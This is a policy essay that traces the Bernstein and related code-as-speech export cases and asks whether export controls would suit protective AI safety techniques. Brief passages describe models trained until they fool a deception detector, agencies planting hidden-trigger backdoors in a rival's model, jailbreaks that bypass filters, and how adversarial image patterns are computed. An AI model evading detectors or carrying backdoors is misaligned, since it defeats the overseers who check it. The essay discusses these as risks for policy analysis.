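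People who object to a licensing law must normally apply for a licence, or show how the law harmed them, before they can challenge it. They can challenge the whole law without doing either, in a facial challenge, if it gives officials broad discretion and is closely enough connected with expression. For example, a town that requires permits for newspaper racks can use them to punish a newspaper it dislikes. It could also refuse the newspaper a building permit for a new printing plant, but that chance comes up too rarely for building permits to be a good tool for censorship. Fletcher thought the encryption rules were like the newspaper rack permits, because officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security and foreign policy interests, and cryptographers had to apply repeatedly. It made no difference that the government had no wish to suppress any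 idea, or that the rules covered only exports, because Bernstein's own right to speak was at stake.

The scheme's safeguards failed in two ways. The 90-day deadline meant little because officials could send an application to the President, who had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not go to court. These failures were enough to make the scheme an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would immediately endanger the country.

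If Congress had given officials a firm deadline and clear criteria, and applicants a quick hearing before a judge, much of Fletcher's argument would not have applied, and the court would have had to decide how much the government may restrict code under a fair procedure. She left that question open and did not decide whether the rules called for strict scrutiny or a more lenient standard. She wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive. She gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any and nobody had given evidence on whether cryptographers use it to express ideas.

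In practice, the panel's order would have covered more than its reasoning did. Fletcher assumed that the Commerce Department could still control object code and encryption hardware. But the rules treated all these things together, and she refused to rewrite them line by line, so she left Patel's broader order in place. She added that controls on encryption might also threaten everybody's privacy, but did not decide that question.

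### Judge Nelson's dissent

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought the majority had treated encryption source code, a tool, as if it were a text. He reasoned that engineers write source code because writing object code directly would take far too long, and that a few keystrokes convert the source code into object code. The resulting program "creates a lockbox of sorts" around a message. In his view, nearly everyone who wants such a program wants it for the lockbox, has no interest in discussing the code and could not read it.

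Nelson objected to letting Bernstein bring a facial challenge, which would strike down the rules for everyone, though he did not deny that Bernstein used code to express ideas. Almost any activity can be expressive on occasion. The Ninth Circuit had recently rejected a facial challenge to a Seattle ordinance against sitting on pavements, although people sometimes sit down to make a point. Nelson thought a facial challenge required a law aimed at speech, or at conduct that people commonly use to express themselves, such as picketing. The export rules covered encryption hardware as well as software, and they let anyone send a printed article containing source code abroad. A government trying to suppress ideas about codes would hardly have exempted printed articles. Nelson would have sent the case back so that Bernstein could argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him, a claim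 Nelson thought he "may very well have".

Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but conceded that Nelson had a valid point about function, and he suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case.

Nelson's description fits most encryption software better than it fits Snuffle. Millions of people used PGP, Philip Zimmermann's email program, and very few of them read its code. Snuffle couldn't encrypt anything without a part it didn't include, and Bernstein had written it to make an argument about the rules. This made him close to an ideal plaintiff, but it also makes the case a weaker guide to how a court would treat a working product. The majority's best answer to Nelson was that a licensing procedure that lets officials refuse for almost any reason will make researchers avoid annoying them, whatever most other people do with the code.

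### How the case ended

The panel's decision never took effect. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of judges, and a majority of the court's active judges agreed. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug ordered the rehearing and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). In January 2000, before the rehearing took place, the government relaxed its rules, and the case went back to Patel.

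Bernstein amended his complaint again because the new rules still required him to notify the government when he put source code online. His lawyers pointed out that nobody had to do so for the same code on paper. The government answered that the case was now very different because a short email had replaced the licence, and that the notices told intelligence agencies what encryption they might encounter abroad.

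At a hearing in October 2002, the Justice Department's lawyer, Tony Coppolino, promised that the government would not enforce several parts of the rules, for instance against cryptographers working together at conferences. That removed the threat Bernstein was suing over. The case history *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch, 2016) dates Patel's final ruling to 8 July 2003 and gives the reason as lack of standing, while Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, describes it as a dismissal for lack of ripeness. Both doctrines keep courts from deciding disputes that have not yet harmed or seriously threatened anyone, so under either one Bernstein could return to court if the government ever seriously threatened to enforce the rules against him. He announced the outcome in an October 2003 press release on cr.yp.to, *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*.

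The case left no binding appellate ruling, because a withdrawn opinion is not precedent, even in the Ninth Circuit. Patel's rulings do not bind other judges, and they concerned rules that the government has since replaced. *Bernstein* is therefore not settled law, though other courts can still adopt its reasoning if they find it convincing.

Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government kept changing the rules to derail his case. The timing partly supports this, since the government moved encryption controls to another department just before one defeat and relaxed the rules before a rehearing it might have lost. But software companies had been pressing for the same changes for years, so it is hard to know how much the lawsuit contributed. Bernstein had asked in 1992 to publish Snuffle without a licence, and he got most of what he wanted.

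### The same code on paper and on disk

Philip Karn, the engineer who could export a cryptography textbook but not its disk, had lost a similar case three weeks before Patel first ruled that code was speech. The U.S. State Department answered him that it was regulating "the conduct of exporting an article that functions to encrypt information", not speech. It also argued that the Justice Department's opinions about cryptographic ideas did not apply to software.

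This was a retreat from the department's position in 1980, when it told researchers to get its approval before discussing such matters with foreigners. By the mid-1990s officials no longer tried to control ideas, but they still tried to control anything a computer could use. Karn's case tested that distinction directly, because it involved the same text in two different media.

Judge Charles Richey, of the federal trial court in Washington, ruled for the government in March 1996. He was willing to assume that the First Amendment protected the source code, but he applied the lenient *O'Brien* test because he thought the government's purpose was to make encryption harder for foreign intelligence targets to use, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. The disk saved those targets from typing in the code, and he would not second-guess officials who thought this mattered. Because the rules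 had moved to the Commerce Department, the appeals court sent the case back in 1997 without approving or overturning his decision.

Richey and Patel disagreed more about which test to apply than about whether code is speech. Richey asked whether the government had a good reason that was unrelated to ideas. Patel asked whether an official could refuse permission without a deadline, a standard or review by a judge. A scheme can easily pass Richey's test and fail Patel's, so the choice of test largely decided each case.

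Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook but required a licence for the programs. In 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled against him, writing that in most cases people export encryption source code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas." Nelson later quoted this reasoning with approval.

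The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that ruling in April 2000. It compared code with a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The court held that source code was protected because it was "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer programming." It sent the case back so that Gwin could consider the relaxed rules.

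*Junger* is less famous than *Bernstein* but has more legal force, because the court never withdrew its opinion. It also protected researchers less. The Sixth Circuit indicated that judges should consider the code's function when they weigh the government's interest, under much the same test Richey used. It recognised that national security could outweigh the right to publish, but did not decide whether it did in this case. The court never ruled that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint.

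### Later rulings on code

Courts have mostly followed *Junger*'s approach since then. They agree that code can be speech but often uphold restrictions on it because of what it does.

The leading example is *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, a 2001 decision by the Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios sued him under a 1998 law against distributing tools that defeat copy protection. Corley had posted both source code and object code, so the court faced the question that Fletcher had left open. It drew no sharp line between the two. It held that instructions a person can understand count as speech, even if a computer is meant to carry them out. The court still upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, because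 the order was aimed at the program's ability to unlock films. The *Freedman* safeguards were unnecessary because the order came from a judge after a trial won by private companies, and no licensing official was involved.

The same court had gone further against a software seller the year before, in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli*. The seller's program gave currency traders instructions on when to buy and sell, which they were supposed to follow without thinking. The court held that instructions used in this purely mechanical way were not protected speech.

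In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington took a similar view in *Green v. Department of Justice*, which concerned the same copy-protection law. One of the plaintiffs, the inventor Andrew Huang, wanted to distribute code for bypassing the encryption on digital video. The court treated the code as speech but thought the law was probably valid, because it was aimed at bypassing digital locks and not at any message in the code.

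The closest modern parallel to Bernstein's case began in 2013, when the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down files for making a pistol with a 3D printer because they might be technical data under the arms-export rules. The group sued and asked for an order letting it post the files while the case continued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused by two to one, without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the files. The majority reasoned that the group could post the files later if it won, but that nobody could recall them once they had spread abroad. Judge Edith Jones dissented, objecting that the ruling left an apparent prior restraint in place. The government settled in 2018, and in 2020 it moved most such files to the Commerce Department's rules, which still require a licence for posting certain gun files online. Once again, the government changed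 its policy before an appeals court had settled the constitutional question.

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning favours the government in almost any dispute about publishing code, because publication is always hard to reverse. Courts in the prior restraint cases start from the opposite concern, that a delay imposed by officials itself seriously injures the speaker.

More recently, prosecutors charged Roman Storm over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. Storm argued that he was being punished for writing code. In 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the charges on that ground, because they concerned what the software did and how he had helped to run it. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the two more serious charges. Unlike Bernstein, Storm faced punishment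 after he had acted, with a judge and jury. The Justice Department's lawyers had recommended that approach in 1981 as safer for the government.

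## Are protective AI techniques like encryption in the ways that mattered?

The judges in Bernstein's case and its relatives argued about how far the government could go in controlling encryption. They said much less about whether controlling it was wise, and anyone who wants to treat AI safety methods the same way has to show that too. The argument from encryption to AI depends on four claims:

1. A government can have good reason to control a purely defensive technique if a rival's use of it would harm the country's own security.
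2. Protective AI techniques would do that kind of harm in a rival's hands.
3. Controls would keep the techniques from the rival, at least for a useful length of time.
4. The cost to the country's own researchers, companies and users would be bearable.

In 1980, the intelligence agencies could make a respectable case that all four premises were true of encryption. The argument about AI fails if any of them is false.

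### Defences that a country wants its rivals to have

To justify controlling a defence, a government needs to show that the harm from a rival having it outweighs the good, some of which may go to the government itself. The best argument for control is that a defence makes the rest of a rival's forces more dangerous, as armour plate and good ciphers do. But that argument also applies to antibiotics, weather forecasts and waterproof boots, which hardly anyone wants to treat as munitions.

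The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) takes the case from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose 2024 article "Keep your enemies safer" is about transferring nuclear safety and security technology. According to the paper, sharing was possible because both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental escalation, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

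The lock's simplicity mattered a great deal, because explaining a lock that is wired deep into a warhead may mean explaining the warhead. Sharing even a simple lock carried a risk, because a government that trusts its locks may feel safe spreading its weapons over more bases. The United States evidently thought sharing was worth that risk.

Cooperation on civil nuclear technology went further. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that the two countries worked together on nuclear power and on civil nuclear safety and security after their political opening in the early 1970s. China had started late in all these areas and was eager to learn. When the U.S. Energy Department proposed new export rules on nuclear technology, it kept a "fast track" for safety-related help to countries that otherwise needed special permission, according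 to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The same proposal was strict enough to cover foreigners working inside the United States. Officials can evidently enforce strict export controls and still approve work faster because its purpose is protective.

The case for controlling an AI technique therefore has to start with what would happen if a rival got it. The case for controlling ciphers still holds, because the United States gained very little from the Soviet army having secure radios.

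### Four techniques in a rival's hands

Suppose a Chinese developer adopts an American misuse filter that blocks requests for help with growing a dangerous pathogen. Fewer of the developer's users can then get that help. The United States loses almost nothing and gains some protection, because a disease released in one country can spread to others.

There are two complications. First, the examples that developers use to train a filter describe what it should block, so an expert might learn from them which questions about pathogens matter most. Bucknall and colleagues note that testing AI models for chemical, biological and nuclear abilities involves sensitive information of this sort. A government could keep the examples secret and let the method circulate. Second, a filter blocks whatever its owner trains it to block, including criticism of the government. That is a reason to hesitate before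 selling one to a dictatorship, but it is a human rights concern, unrelated to the reasons for controlling encryption. Restricting sales may also come too late to matter, since Bucknall and colleagues list several monitoring products that anyone can already find, including LLM Guard and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety.

A tool that detects deception inside a model is harder to judge. A good one could let the rival's engineers discover that a model was hiding something before they let it run a power grid or a weapons laboratory, which would benefit other countries too. But if an American intelligence agency had tampered with the rival's model, for instance by secretly adding training examples that made it misbehave on a hidden signal, the tool might expose the tampering and the agency would lose its access. This would be very close to what the NSA feared from good ciphers. Agencies keep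 such operations secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether there is any access to lose.

Another reason to keep some details of a deception detector private is that if developers train a model until it passes, the model may learn to fool the detector and go on deceiving. But American developers could spoil the detector this way as easily as Chinese ones, so this is a reason to be careful with the details everywhere, but hardly a reason for export control.

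The closest match for armour plate is a defence for military vision systems. A drone's image classifier might correctly label a tank, then label it a bus once somebody has painted a calculated pattern on its roof. To find the pattern, the attacker works out how a small change to each part of the image would shift the classifier's answer, changes every part slightly in the direction of the wrong answer, and repeats. In adversarial training, a common defence, the developer uses the same calculation to make many manipulated images, labels them correctly and adds them to the classifier's training data.

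If a rival's drones have this defence, the opposing army loses a form of camouflage and perhaps some of its tanks. The loss is direct and falls on one side, as it did with ciphers, and little offsets it. Adversarial training can make a classifier slightly worse at ordinary images, so the rival's drones would not necessarily make fewer mistakes about real buses. The comparison with encryption works well here. But academics have been publishing the general method for more than a decade. Only the details of a particular weapon would still be worth protecting, such as its cameras, training images and known blind spots, and armed forces already keep those secret.

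Knowledge of a weakness in a rival's safeguards, such as a prompt that makes the rival's model ignore its filter, is different again. It is attack knowledge, though people who study defences often produce it. Telling the rival would let it fix the weakness, and an agency that had been exploiting the weakness could no longer do so, just as the NSA would have lost a source of intelligence by telling a foreign ministry that its code was broken.

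The main objection to keeping such a weakness secret is that models other than the rival's usually have it too. Developers build their models in similar ways, and a trick that works on one often works on others. A country that keeps the weakness secret therefore leaves its own models exposed, as the export-grade keys behind FREAK and Logjam left American websites exposed. Competing companies have sometimes chosen to tell each other about weaknesses. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found, including that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were more vulnerable in simulated abuse tests, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. This is weak evidence about what governments would do, because two companies in the same city have much less to fear from each other than two armies do.

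### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI kept quiet

A much more serious example of withheld attack knowledge came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always been there. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and they have restricted access to the findings.

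Only a few months earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither finding affected any system in use. The difference in treatment is reasonable, because researchers can safely publish a weakness that exposes nobody but have good reason to hold back one that attackers could exploit before users have had time to switch.

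The December statement is a poor precedent for controlling AI safety research, though somebody will probably cite it as one. The companies kept quiet about how to break ciphers while urging people to adopt better ciphers as fast as possible. The replacements are the government's published post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, and both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to them in the first half of 2027. The secrecy also becomes less necessary as people switch. Keeping a defence secret would instead leave people unprotected for as long as the secrecy lasted.

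The companies also described their restraint as voluntary. Admiral Inman had asked academics for voluntary restraint too, but he was worried about new ciphers as well as new attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Safer AI may also be more usable AI

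When a foreign army used weak ciphers, it bore nearly all of the harm, and the countries reading its messages benefited. But a rival's unsafe AI can hurt people anywhere, for example by helping a terrorist make a pathogen or by escaping its developer's control. The United States would therefore be better off if its rivals had misuse filters, and probably deception detectors too, which reverses the argument for controlling them.

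The best reply is that people use what they trust. A general won't deploy an AI system that he thinks might turn on his own troops, and a technique that fixes that problem would let him deploy it. Some safety research has also made AI more useful. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers and improves its performance as well as its behaviour. They also accept that advances in safety can make a system more suitable for deployment.

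To use made-up numbers, suppose a rival runs 100 AI systems, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, so it can expect two accidents. A technique from abroad cuts the chance to 1%. If the rival still runs 100 systems, it can expect one accident. If it now trusts them enough to run 300, it can expect three, and it has three times as many systems working for it. Halving the accident rate reduces the expected number of accidents only if the rival ends up running fewer than twice as many systems.

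This argument is reasonable and may be right for some military systems, but its weakness is the assumption that a rival without the technique would hold back. Withholding it does most to restrain cautious rivals, who need the least restraint. A government afraid of losing a race may deploy its systems even if they are unsafe, in which case withholding the technique only keeps the accident rate at 2%.

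The published debate has mostly been about cooperation between rivals. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments agreed that many of AI's risks are international and best addressed together. A series of meetings between Western and Chinese academics has called for joint work on ways to verify claims about AI systems. Others are suspicious of any cooperation on AI with a rival and argue that it could pose unacceptable risks to national security. Bucknall and his 21 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, tried to work out which kinds of safety research justify the suspicion. They considered four dangers:

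- The research might advance dangerous abilities everywhere.
- It might help the rival catch up.
- It might reveal secrets about something else, such as the weak points of a country's power or telephone networks.
- It might give the rival's staff a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

All four are side effects. The list does not include a rival's AI becoming safer, unless the rival's greater willingness to use that AI counts as catching up.

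On this basis they judged verification and shared protocols easier than the other areas. Verification includes proving how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Shared protocols, such as common rules for reporting accidents, are mostly common knowledge put in writing. They thought shared infrastructure was harder, because computers for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Testing models for dangerous abilities was harder too, because testers have to draw out a model's best performance, and the techniques for doing so are useful in themselves. Testers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it better at many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some models. They considered testing the systems that monitor an AI less risky than testing the AI itself, which is encouraging for filters and detectors.

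Their paper does not try to settle whether a government should control safety research. It leaves out the specific benefits of cooperation in each area, and it concerns working with a rival, which is a much closer relationship than letting the rival read a journal. A government could sensibly refuse to share a computing centre with China and still let its own researchers publish freely. Bucknall and colleagues do suggest that a state could share a technique that reliably stops AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, if sharing lowered the risk to the world and revealed no commercial or military secrets. The permissive action link met much the same conditions.

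### Whether a rival would go without

The best reason to think controls might work is that they delayed strong encryption, mainly because a few American companies made most of the world's software. A few companies also train the most capable AI models, and some protective techniques require access to those models, a great deal of computing power and unwritten practical skill. A large majority of American researchers' AI safety papers have no foreign co-author. AI advances so quickly that keeping a rival a year behind might be useful.

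But safety research spreads mainly as papers and code, which the encryption controls were worst at stopping. The United States would also need other countries to join in, and the main international body for coordinating such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is not much help. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* points out that Russia is a member.

Controls would have to break up partnerships that already exist. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, and since 2017 American AI safety papers have had more foreign co-authors from China than from any other country.

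Rivals also have their own reasons to invent these techniques. Researchers at Stanford and MIT rediscovered GCHQ's secret method within a few years because computer users needed it. The need is more obvious with AI, since any developer whose chatbot gives out dangerous instructions or ignores its users will look for a fix or make one. Chinese companies are clearly interested, since 17 of them signed voluntary safety commitments in 2024. In the 1990s, by contrast, most foreign customers didn't care enough about encryption to look for an alternative to the weak American kind.

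Controls would probably work best for methods that depend on a particular company's models and stay inside that company. Those methods are also the least useful to a rival, because its models are different.

### The cost at home, and the control on intrusion software

The optimistic view of the controls' domestic effects is that American cryptography survived them and became the best in the world. A later, better-intentioned attempt to control security software offers another test.

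After the Arab Spring uprisings, it emerged that repressive governments had spied on dissidents with surveillance software from Western companies. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to control the trade (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Under this voluntary arrangement, the members, then 41 countries, agree on a list of items to control, and each writes its own export rules.

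The members defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or alters data or changes a program's normal path so that it follows outside instructions. They controlled the tools for creating, operating and delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They left the software itself uncontrolled, apparently so that researchers could keep exchanging samples of malicious code.

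Defensive researchers were alarmed because they used the same methods every day. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts a running program and redirects it. Malware writers like it, but other engineers use it to repair and monitor programs, including old ones that can't be updated any other way. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by changing the operating system's normal execution path, as the definition described. The control also seemed to cover tools that automatically write attacks on faulty software. These tools help defenders because a working attack proves that a fault is dangerous, so developers know which of their thousands of faults to fix first.

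The Commerce Department's proposed version of the rule, in May 2015, made matters worse by dropping exemptions that would have covered many commercial security products and including no exception for research. The department received almost 300 comments, many of them warning that the control on technology could cripple legitimate research. It backed down, and the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, announced in a letter excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment (2016) that the United States would ask Wassenaar's members to remove the control on technology altogether. The members declined to change the text that year.

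In December 2017 the members agreed on a compromise that narrowed the control on tools to those for the "command and control" of intrusion software and exempted technology exchanged to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Katie Moussouris, one of two outside technical experts who helped with the wording, wrote in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity* that paperwork under the old text could have delayed the response to an attack like the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. She did not name a case in which this had happened, although every member except the United States had already put the control into its own rules. Hinck thought the changes still left some legitimate security tools in doubt, because their users were neither reporting a vulnerability nor responding to an attack.

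The American rule finally appeared in October 2021, and it was fairly mild. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the rule lets companies export these tools to most countries without a licence, unless they know or have reason to know that someone will use them to break into a system without permission. It doesn't cover published software. The bureau worked out that 120 of 980 shipments made in 2020 under entries that the rule changed would have needed a licence. It estimated that an application would take about half an hour to fill in.

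This suggests that a government can control software without imposing too great a burden, though the solution took eight years and a second round of international negotiations, and it depended on telling attack from defence. Officials could exempt defenders because the control was aimed at attackers. A control on protective AI techniques could not include the same exemption, because protection is their only purpose. Officials would have to decide which defenders to license, and those who wanted to work with foreign colleagues would have to wait for a decision.

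Controls aimed at foreigners can also cut off Americans. In June 2026, the government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two of Anthropic's models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes the order as a blanket ban in practice. A similar order on safety research would affect laboratories where many of the researchers are foreign.

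The greatest harm from controls might take years to appear. Bratus and colleagues blamed the encryption controls for much of the internet's later insecurity. The rules made strong encryption legally risky just as engineers were designing the internet's main protocols, and those protocols matured without encryption at their core. Bratus and colleagues could not prove what the internet would have looked like without the controls, but they expected controls on security research to do more damage. Cryptography in the 1990s already had a mature mathematical theory, while computer security researchers were still learning mostly from practice. If they were right about that difference, AI safety is in a worse position than either field, because it has less theory and developers are already building their models into products that people will use for years.

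## Which government powers could reach protective AI research today

No American export rule or draft rule appears to control protective AI techniques by name. An agency that wanted to restrict one would have to use a power written for another purpose, as the NSA did when it used the patent system to restrict encryption devices. The main powers from that period all still exist. They apply most strongly to work that the government funds or companies keep private, and barely apply to papers that anyone can download. In June 2026 the Commerce Department stretched one of these powers to cover the mere use of a commercial AI model, and no court has ruled on whether it had the authority to do so.

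### Government work and government money

The government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls. This usually includes safety research done at a weapons laboratory or under a defence contract, so officials could classify a method for detecting tampering in a military model just as they could classify the model itself.

Private developers are now doing more of their safety work alongside the government. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to let government testers examine its most advanced models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to share the new safeguards it builds after someone finds a serious jailbreak (a way around a model's protections), and to set up teams to work on the government's priorities. If government testers write a report on how to defeat a filter, officials can classify the report because the government produced it.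 The filter belongs to Anthropic, so officials could classify it only if an agreement gave the government some ownership or control of it.

The born-secret rule could apply to filters that block questions about designing nuclear weapons. A developer building such a filter needs examples of what to block, and accurate examples might contain nuclear information that is restricted no matter who wrote it. Congress has passed no similar rule for AI.

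In September 1985, President Reagan issued NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, a directive that gives universities some extra protection. It followed the National Academies' 1982 study, which found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology but that universities and open publication contributed little to the loss. The directive made it government policy to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind, the funding agency has to classify it, and should consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. It may not restrict unclassified work, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

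That exception is large because the export-control laws are statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described academics' relief at the directive and then warned that a more careful reading revealed a loophole. A president could also withdraw the directive, since it is only executive policy. The directive's definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary work, so it does not protect a safety method that a company keeps secret.

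### Patent filings and weapons

A secrecy order could stop an inventor from disclosing a protective AI technique, but only if someone applied for a patent on it. The most likely candidate is a defence for a military vision system, such as training that stops a drone from mistaking a painted tank for a bus. The armed services request most secrecy orders, and they would be at a disadvantage if an enemy adopted that defence. An intelligence agency might object to a tool that exposes tampering with a model, for the same reasons the NSA once objected to good ciphers. A filter for a public chatbot is a much less likely target. Published counts sort secrecy orders by agency and type but not by subject, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them covers AI safety work.

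Most safety researchers could avoid secrecy orders by publishing without filing for a patent. For those who do file, an order can also lead to export controls. The Commerce Department does not control information in patents or published patent applications unless a secrecy order covers it, according to the *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* from its Bureau of Industry and Security. An inventor whose application a foreign patent office had already published could therefore still face export controls on it if an American agency then obtained an order.

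The State Department's arms rules, the ITAR, cover protective techniques built for weapons. In 1978 the Ninth Circuit read "technical data" to mean information significantly and directly related to a particular munition. That would include the training images and known blind spots of one drone's classifier, but not a general paper on making image classifiers harder to fool. The ITAR also exclude information in the public domain, as the University of Pittsburgh's *Education and Research* explains, but this exclusion does not apply to hardware.

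Relying on public information gives less protection to someone who works directly for a foreign military. The ITAR cover defence services as well as data, so an American who helped a foreign air force harden its drones could need approval even if every method came from a textbook.

The State Department could go further and add some class of AI safety software to the Munitions List, which would repeat the encryption policy almost exactly. As in Bernstein's case, a court could review the law behind the listing but not the listing itself. Nothing suggests that the department is planning such a listing.

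### What the Commerce Department leaves alone

The EAR cover nearly everything in the United States and every American-made item abroad, but most of these items can be exported without a licence. Items not on the control list fall into a leftover category called EAR99, and companies can usually export them freely except to embargoed countries or forbidden customers. An ordinary misuse filter would probably be classified as EAR99.

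The EAR exclude some information altogether, most importantly published material. As of August 2026, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online version of its regulations, counts technology or software as published once people can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website or handing it out at a conference open to the interested public is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that an author intends to publish and sends to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers. In 1980 the department told physicists that they needed permission to discuss bubble memory with foreign guests, but under the current rule they could send those guests their papers in advance.

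BIS wrote this exclusion and has already made two exceptions to it. Some encryption software stays under the EAR even after publication, and so do files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. BIS could try to add a third exception for some class of AI safety code, and the encryption exception shows that a protective purpose would not prevent this. The current rules also keep the distinction that Philip Karn challenged in the 1990s, since a printed book of encryption source code is exempt but the same code on a disk is not.

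The other main exclusion is for fundamental research, defined much as it was in Reagan's directive. It covers research whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or security reasons. The exclusion does not depend on who funds the research, so a company's laboratory can qualify as easily as a university's.

A laboratory can lose the exclusion without meaning to. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* explains that results become subject to the EAR once somebody decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. Suppose a developer invents a way to detect deception in models and withholds the details because it fears that other developers would train their models to evade it. Withholding the details makes the method subject to the EAR. The developer does not necessarily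 need a licence, but the government could require one.

Prepublication review can also affect whether work qualifies for the fundamental research exclusion. A sponsor can check a paper to protect its own confidential information or patent rights without affecting the exclusion, but the work doesn't qualify if the sponsor has a general right to refuse publication. If researchers voluntarily show a paper to the government, the work qualifies when they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. The Public Cryptography Study Group's scheme let authors ignore the NSA and publish anyway. An author who did that today would have a weaker claim to the fundamental research exclusion, although the separate exclusion for published work should apply once the paper was out.

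The table shows how these rules would treat one invented example, a program that detects deception in AI models.

| What the laboratory does | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|
| Posts the paper and code for anyone to download | Not covered |
| Sends a draft to a foreign reviewer, intending to publish | Not covered |
| Teaches the method in a listed university course | Not covered |
| Keeps the source code secret but shows it to a foreign engineer in California | A deemed export, which needs a licence only if a list entry or a letter requires one |
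| Lets the same engineer run the compiled program | Not a deemed export, because that rule leaves out object code |
| Sends the compiled program to an office abroad | An export, which needs a licence only if a list entry or a letter requires one |

### Laboratories with foreign staff

The deemed-export rule treats sharing the code with the foreign engineer in California as an export to the country of her most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply if she has become a permanent resident of the United States.

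For now this makes little difference to most safety research, because little of it needs a licence for any country. If BIS put a protective technique on its control list, a laboratory that kept the technique secret would have to get licences for some of its staff, move them to other work, or publish the technique. Publishing would be simplest, so the control would give laboratories a reason to release what it was meant to restrict.

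According to Berkeley Lab, a government-funded laboratory in California, a project loses the fundamental research exclusion if it accepts limits on its team members' citizenship. A laboratory that kept foreigners off a sensitive project as a precaution could therefore have to worry about sharing the results with any foreigner who works there.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes that American AI companies keep recruiting abroad and vet staff according to the risk each person poses. That seems to suit safety research better than a rule based on nationality, because many of the researchers are foreign, though vetting would still slow hiring.

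### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The government first tried to control AI models by a general rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Commerce Department published an export rule that mostly concerned AI chips but also created a control list entry, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models.

The entry applied to the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. A computer performing a billion billion operations a second would need a little over three years to do that many. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights to any other country. Officials would normally have approved exports to a group of close allies and refused the rest, according to the National Law Review. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion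 Rule (US BIS)* (2025) also covered weights produced in foreign data centres that ran on controlled American chips.

Published weights were exempt because published technology falls outside the EAR. A developer could therefore have avoided the control by letting everyone download its model, including people in China. But the rule could still cover a new model made by training an open one much further. Companies headquartered in the allied countries also did not need licences to share weights with foreign staff who were permanent regular employees.

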